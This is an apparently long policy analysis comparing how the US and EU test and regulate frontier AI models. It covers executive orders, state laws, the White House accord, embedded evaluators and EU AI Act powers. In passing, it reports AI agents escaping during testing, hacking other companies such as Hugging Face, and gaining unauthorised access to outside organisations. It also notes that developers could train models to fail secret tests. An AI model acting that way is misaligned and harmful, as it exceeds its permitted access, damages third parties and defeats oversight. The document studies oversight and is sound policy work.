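Most of the models that Britain's institute examines come from American companies, and the American government also tests them by agreement. In June 2026 President Trump added a second, partly classified scheme for models that are good at hacking. Developers can decline both. The compulsory rules come from the states. California and New York have passed laws that let them fine developers for failing to disclose certain risks and accidents, but neither state can demand to test a model.

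### An institute with three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and the joint tests with Britain followed that autumn. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements had no provision for informing the public about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

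On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The institute survived, but that June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" a few months after its British counterpart did. CAISI kept testing models, and in 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of developers with agreements to five, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

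By October 2026 the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" in government use.

The centre's funding has not kept up with its work. It still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. Its staff is small, and some have left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company that the centre inspects. But a respected federal tester might be useful to OpenAI if it made state regulation look unnecessary.

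The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. On the available evidence, the United States scores 1 for capacity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, may have many more people testing models, but its part in the work is classified.

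In June 2026 the centre reportedly came under new limits on what it could publish. By August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems. It had not resumed by November.

Control over the centre was shifting at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

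The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts, which both rely on anonymous sources, may describe two stages of one change, or the plan may have shrunk between October and November.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that a small, poorly funded body might get more attention and money if it worked closer to the president. Britain's institute made a similar move to the Cabinet Office in the same year and still publishes. The American centre was never independent of political appointees, since the commerce secretary, who has a duty to promote American business, already controlled it. The end of publication is the greater loss, because outsiders can no longer check whether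 anyone has softened the findings.

The United States barely scores 1 for independence. As in Britain, government staff do the testing and their superiors can redirect them. The score would fall to 0 if officials responsible for promoting the industry turned out to be choosing what the centre tests and publishes.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. The White House had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but it now considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which such models would reach the public only after being "proven safe".

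The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. A draft from May had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed version settled on 30. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with five steps:

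1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. Officials set a threshold on those tests. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
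4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The first two steps are the only mandatory ones, and they apply to officials. A developer that never asks for a determination breaks no rule. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave access for only two days would still be taking part. But the period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If government testers kept their access, they could have more than a month before a general launch.

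The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. Officials may share their assessments with the developer, but this part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The designation also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside it. The centre could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

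The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could go undetected if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would be an attractive target for thieves.

The federal government scores 1 for legal basis because both the order and the centre's agreements are voluntary. It scores 2 for access, but this score is less secure than Britain's. Five leading developers have signed agreements, and September's dispute over British testing suggests that American officials expect to see new frontier models before anyone else. But without recent published results, it is hard to know how often or how deeply they test.

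### The NSA's double role and the secret framework

Much of the criticism of the order concerns the NSA. Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government could tell if the tests measured the wrong thing, or if officials applied them carelessly.

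Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the tests, so the NSA does not write the standard alone. But the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director straight after a phrase about determining the threshold, which could mean that the director sets the threshold, designates particular models, or does both. On any of these readings, the other agencies are only consulted at that point, and the order provides for no outside check or appeal.

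Under Liu's remedy, the Defense Department would appoint some existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, but officials would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified work, and they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers. Because the NSA is part of that department, the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. A second team of specialists would still probably catch some errors, but it would also lengthen the process, which matters when the whole review may last no more than 30 days.

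She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. A company with that status gets early access to a model that can find flaws in the company's own systems and, presumably, in its competitors'. There is currently no public rule for deciding which banks or software firms should have that advantage.

The White House has also kept the voluntary framework secret, although the order classified only the tests. Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, and talks on the next steps were reported to be under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework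 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, 28 organisations in all, asked Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the framework might favour the largest developers if only those companies had seen it, and that Congress could not sensibly legislate on frontier models without knowing what the government was already doing.

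The government has reasonable grounds for keeping part of the scheme secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to fail them and avoid the designation. Foreign governments and criminals might also learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials worry about most. Companies will be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect its details, as promised in the order. The letter's signatories accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding some portions.

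These reasons apply to the tests and to individual models. They don't explain why the government should hide the steps a developer goes through, the agencies involved or the rules for choosing partners. The British and American institutes published the results of their joint tests in 2024, and developers kept cooperating. The government could surely publish the procedure while keeping the test questions and scores secret.

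### When voluntary is not quite voluntary

TechTarget suggested that developers working for federal agencies or bidding for government contracts may feel unable to refuse testing. They might reasonably worry that a refusal would count against them, even if nobody said so.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. The order's ban on compulsory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only the section on testing frontier models and leaves the government's existing legal powers unchanged. Export control law was written to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, but the government could also use it against a model with paying customers around the world.

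The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this episode might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. A developer might cooperate more readily once it knows what the government can do to its business, or it might conclude that showing officials a model's most alarming abilities would risk losing its foreign customers. Hall and Soskice give much the same reason for firms' reluctance to share information with governments.

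Under the definitions used here, the United States scores 2 for power to act on findings, because it has restricted access to a frontier model and enforced the restriction. A stricter reader could give it 1, because export controls decide only which foreigners may use a model and could not address a danger to Americans from a model sold only to Americans. The government also has a testing programme, but no rule or settled procedure connects CAISSI's findings to a restriction.

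### The White House Accord

Public worry about AI grew over the summer of 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of several companies for lunch at the White House, and the meeting produced a signed accord.

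Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list six signatories besides the president:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that AI models run on
- Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX

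Microsoft has a testing agreement with the government but is not on this list. With Meta it is the other way round.

The accord contains four voluntary steps. Companies would put "robust internal controls" in place, and an independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

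Most of this vocabulary comes from company accounts. American law already expects large listed companies to have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with the auditor. This fits Hall and Soskice's expectation that countries adapt existing institutions to new problems. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards, which the accord lacks, and can be sued or barred from practice for bad work. An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's controls worked as the company intended, which would provide little evidence of whether they were strict enough.

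The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a board of about ten people might oversee the accord. A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force was to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. By November the White House had commissioned a report on AI risks from its science advisers but had still not said how it would monitor the companies' promises.

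Several companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that researchers, including safety researchers, need. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust, citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

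The text itself says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. On the day of the signing, however, senators blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models compulsory, and Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Other proposals for compulsory testing have advanced no further. One House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing of frontier models.

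The closeness between the government and the companies at this lunch fits poorly with one part of the market-type theory. If associations shield firms from scrutiny, a liberal government with weaker associations should find it easier to be strict. But executives in a liberal economy can get close to a president without an association. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that the accord was a favour, but it does suggest that firms can gain political protection individually, a possibility that the derivation above omits.

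### California and New York

Federal officials relied on voluntary commitments, but California and New York passed binding laws. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Both laws apply to developers rather than to the businesses that use their models.

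| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations | The same, as amended |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
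| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| State's right to test a model before release | None | None |

Both laws mainly require a company to publish a safety plan explaining how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models, reduces the risk and keeps the models secure. The company can remove sensitive details from the public version. California also requires a report on each new frontier model when the developer releases it. The state can fine a company that publishes nothing, makes false statements about serious risks or ignores its own plan. But because the company writes the plan, it can make compliance easier by keeping the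 plan vague.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's in ordinary cases but longer in an emergency. The definitions may matter more than the deadlines, because both laws are about catastrophes. CSIS found that the American bills it examined set the threshold at between 50 and 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, the break-in might not be a reportable incident.

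A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with the full set of duties, and far less for the largest. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits, which are the pressures that disclosure rules in a liberal economy are meant to rely on.

Neither law lets state officials examine a model before release or block its release. California's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. New York's bill at first required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the signed version did not. California's legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois has since approved a law, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

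Federal testers can examine unreleased models only if the developer agrees. State officials can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate, but they can demand only documents. California would score 2 for legal basis on its own, since its law is in force and obliges developers to give information. New York would also score 2 from January 2027. The national score stays at 1 because CAISSI has no part in enforcing either law and cannot use them to obtain a model.

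The federal government and the states share one market economy, so market type cannot explain why the rules for California's developers range from voluntary federal agreements to state laws backed by fines. These developers raise money from the same investors and hire from the same pool of engineers as others in the country. Party politics is a simpler explanation, since Democrats govern all three states and a Republican is president. Market type better explains the form of oversight, since each of these governments chose disclosure, separate agreements or audits, and none asked an industry association to write and enforce the rules.

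### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter set of national rules and has tried several ways to get rid of state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, then dropped it. That July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatened some of the states' funding.

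An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models. The threat to funding may be more effective, though California seems unlikely to give up SB 53 over a grant programme.

In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for legislation instead. Its recommendations, set out in the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), were still only a proposal at the start of July. In the autumn Anthropic wrote a confidential draft bill of its own. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.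 Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

By the elections of November 2026 Congress had not overridden either act. Developers would like one rulebook in place of several, and safety advocates want a federal power to test models, which no state has provided. A deal between them could produce a stronger system than the present one, but it could also replace the only binding duties that American developers now have with something like the accord. CSIS argues that Congress should treat the state laws as experiments to learn from. These laws are similar enough that a national version would not be difficult to draft.

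### Private assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers began letting outside experts work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

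OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People who work inside a company can see things that a government tester with a few weeks' access to a finished model might miss. They can ask engineers why a safeguard failed, or find out what the company is doing with an unannounced model. This could be especially useful for assessing the risks from internal use that worried the British committee. The assessors also have a clearer right to publish than CAISI's staff now seem to have.

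The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, however. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their conclusions. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A contract might protect the assessors while it lasts, but a company can decline to renew it, so a nonprofit that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. When a report is redacted, readers can see that something is missing, but they have to trust the company that it removed a trade secret and not something embarrassing.

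Delays may do more harm than in other industries because developers now replace their models quickly. A report held back for two months could describe a model that most customers have already stopped using. If the assessors find something dangerous, they have no more power than the British institute to make the company act.

These arrangements do not change the American scores, which measure what governments do, but they closely fit the market-type theory's prediction about form. Each company has negotiated with its own assessors, and the terms vary by contract. State law slightly supports these arrangements, because SB 53 requires the developers it covers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. If Anthropic or OpenAI quietly ended its programme, the change should appear in the disclosures for its next model.

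## The European Union: a regulator with legal powers over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand access to a frontier model and order its developer to take it off the market. Neither the British institute nor the American centre has these powers. They come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office began by sending developers written questions. In September 2026, the EU obtained one of Anthropic's most restricted models for testing, but only after months of negotiation and after other organisations had received it.

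### One regulator for 27 economies

The EU acts for liberal and coordinated economies, and for mixed ones such as France, so it cannot serve as a liberal or a coordinated case. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and adds the EU separately as a "supranational comparator".

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An Irish or German regulator therefore can't open its own case against OpenAI under those rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts this as a strength. EU data protection law depends on 27 national authorities, and critics say some of them have too few staff and apply the law inconsistently.

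A developer faces the same regulator and rules in Ireland, a liberal market economy, as in Germany, a coordinated one. Market type can therefore explain little about how this part of the law works in different member states. It may still have influenced what governments wanted from the Act, since France and Germany pressed for lighter rules on these models during the negotiations.

### The powers in order

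The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

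| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52 | Define models with systemic risk and oblige developers to notify the Commission of them | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 91 | Lets the Commission demand documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | Lets it require corrections, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
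| Article 101 | Lets it fine developers | 2 August 2026 |

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so the EU's rules cover more models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive well before release, but it does not let officials test the model. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission decides.

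Article 55 gives the developer four main duties: to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft and attack.

To check any of this, the Commission normally starts with Article 91, which lets it ask for technical documentation, training data summaries and the developer's reports on its models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a developer does not answer, and a developer that ignores that one risks a fine.

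Article 92 applies when those documents are not enough, or when the Commission's panel of outside scientists formally alerts it to a systemic risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the software interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code. Before demanding access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.

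If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may hold a dialogue at this stage too, and if the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials settle many of their cases in a similar way, but the White House accord has no equivalent.

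Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The flat sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU maximum also applies to developers that withhold information or refuse access, so a company can't escape the risk of a large fine by refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

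None of these provisions creates a licence like the one a company needs before it can sell a new medicine in Europe. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and it does not have to wait for a set period after notifying the Commission about one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear on this point, because most of its duties concern models that a company places on the EU market. Even if officials may evaluate a model before release, they are not required to, and the developer can release it before they finish.

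Developers' duties took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines during that year. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters little at the frontier, where developers have since replaced most of those models.

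The Digital Omnibus, amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. It also made the AI Office responsible for supervising applications, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own models, and AI inside very large online platforms. Christoph warned before the amendments passed that these tasks would further strain an already understaffed office.

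### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms and does not explain, for example, how thorough a risk assessment has to be. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Telecom Live's *Musk’s xAI to sign EU’s AI code of practice*. They wrote several drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for the few that make the most advanced models.

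Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. It submits the framework to the AI Office and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level of risk. The Code has the same weakness as California's law, because the developer sets the level itself. The developer also writes a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, which it should normally submit to the AI Office by the day of release.

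The voluntary code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or has searched properly and found nobody qualified. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Europe kept its version, though a determined company might be able to interpret the exceptions broadly.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

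- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The underlying duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. The European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

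The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list either, so the AI Office may find it harder to check the models it knows least about.

The process looks partly like coordination in Hall and Soskice's sense, since public authorities set a framework and worked out the details with firms. But independent experts wrote the text, whereas the theory suggests an industry association would have, and officials can enforce the statute behind it. Because 27 different economies share the Code, it isn't evidence for or against the prediction about any one type of economy.

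### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. She did not name the companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close talks with them for months.

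The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. This was a lot of correspondence for a small office, and it was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The Commission sharpened its language in September, after the summer's hacking incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. But it can only recall a model that is on sale in the EU, and it would not disclose which versions of the models were available there.

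On 9 October Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The British AI minister made much the same appeal that month. Virkkunen has far more legal power than he does, but her appeal was also a request, since the Act requires developers to test their models but does not require a regulator to approve the results before release.

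Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In October, Virkkunen described the requests as covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the two reports may describe the same letters.

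This was a modest use of power, but it went beyond what British officials can do. It is unclear whether the Commission has since evaluated a model under Article 92, demanded changes or started proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The EU scores 2 for legal basis because developers must provide information and face penalties if they refuse. It also scores 2 for power to act, because a power counts once it is in force, even if officials have never used it. The American score of 2 is based instead on a restriction that officials imposed.

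### Incidents during testing

The investigation covers the OpenAI agents' escape and attack on Hugging Face, and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Its outcome may depend on whether the Act applies to tests inside a company. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers such testing.

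There are also good arguments that the exemption does not cover the test. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although its drafters had planned trials in mind and may not have meant to include an accidental escape. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it can hardly argue that the test took place before the model reached the market.

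The EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling. If it agreed with the lawyers, the AI Office would have strong powers over models that the public can use but very weak powers over models that companies run internally. The British committee complained of the same gap in Britain, which has no comparable law.

Politicians have also disagreed about whether the reporting duty worked. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv links to its own earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be right if the notification came after the blog post, or if the AI Office received it and did not tell Parliament. Under the Code, the company would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity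 breach, so the news could have become public first.

### Staff, advisers and independence

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In late July, Stan put the number of staff in the unit that evaluates models at 36. The two figures may count slightly different groups, but both are much smaller than the British institute's technical staff of more than 100.

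The EU was also slow to start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted in 2024 that the AI Office had gone more than 104 days without a head of AI safety or a chief scientist. The British institute had hired researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies within 81 days. By August 2026 the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission is recruiting more staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times as many as the current safety unit has.

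The Commission gets some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It can also call on the 60 independent experts of its Scientific Panel. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself.

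On this evidence, the EU scores 1 for capacity. A team of about 40 puts it close to a 2, but the AI Office has not yet shown publicly that it can design and run its own tests of a frontier model. Published results from even one thorough evaluation would be a good reason to raise the score.

The EU also scores 1 for independence. National ministers cannot redirect the AI Office, and no developer controls it, but it is part of the Commission and answers to a commissioner who also wants European companies to adopt AI. Even Abate's job covers innovation and adoption along with testing. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which readers may need to consult. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI. It would be hard to fill a 60-person panel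 with people who understand frontier models and have never worked with a developer.

### Five months for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is based in Greece and is separate from the AI Office. On 10 September 2026, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, though Regnier did not specify whether it received them before their release.

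Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a limited number of approved partners in June, three months before ENISA got access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months. They would therefore have begun in April, when Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model, so the two sides probably started negotiating over one version and ended with access to a later one. Britain's institute, by contrast, had tested Mythos before launch.

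American export controls may have caused some of the delay. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by about the beginning of June, but the controls of 12 June then shut out foreign users. The Commission responded that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It could do little else, because European law can penalise Anthropic for refusing access to a model it sells in Europe but cannot lift an American export control.

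It is also doubtful whether the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos 5 under Article 92. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer that supplies a model only to selected organisations elsewhere can argue that the Act doesn't cover it. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models in this way, so the EU's right of access may be weakest for the models where it matters most. A developer that does this loses European customers, and European banks and power companies lose a tool that could find flaws in their systems.

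Anthropic granted access less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and the talks had begun long before. Anthropic may also have preferred to deal with ENISA, which does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If so, the EU accidentally created the arrangement some people want for Britain, in which one body tests models and another punishes developers. The separation is far from complete, since ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

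The EU scores 1 for access because ENISA has examined a model that the general public cannot use and has received models from two leading developers. But these arrangements are recent, and the best-documented one began three months after other organisations got the model. Someone who treats the June release to partners as the real deployment could reasonably score the EU 0.

### Law or early access

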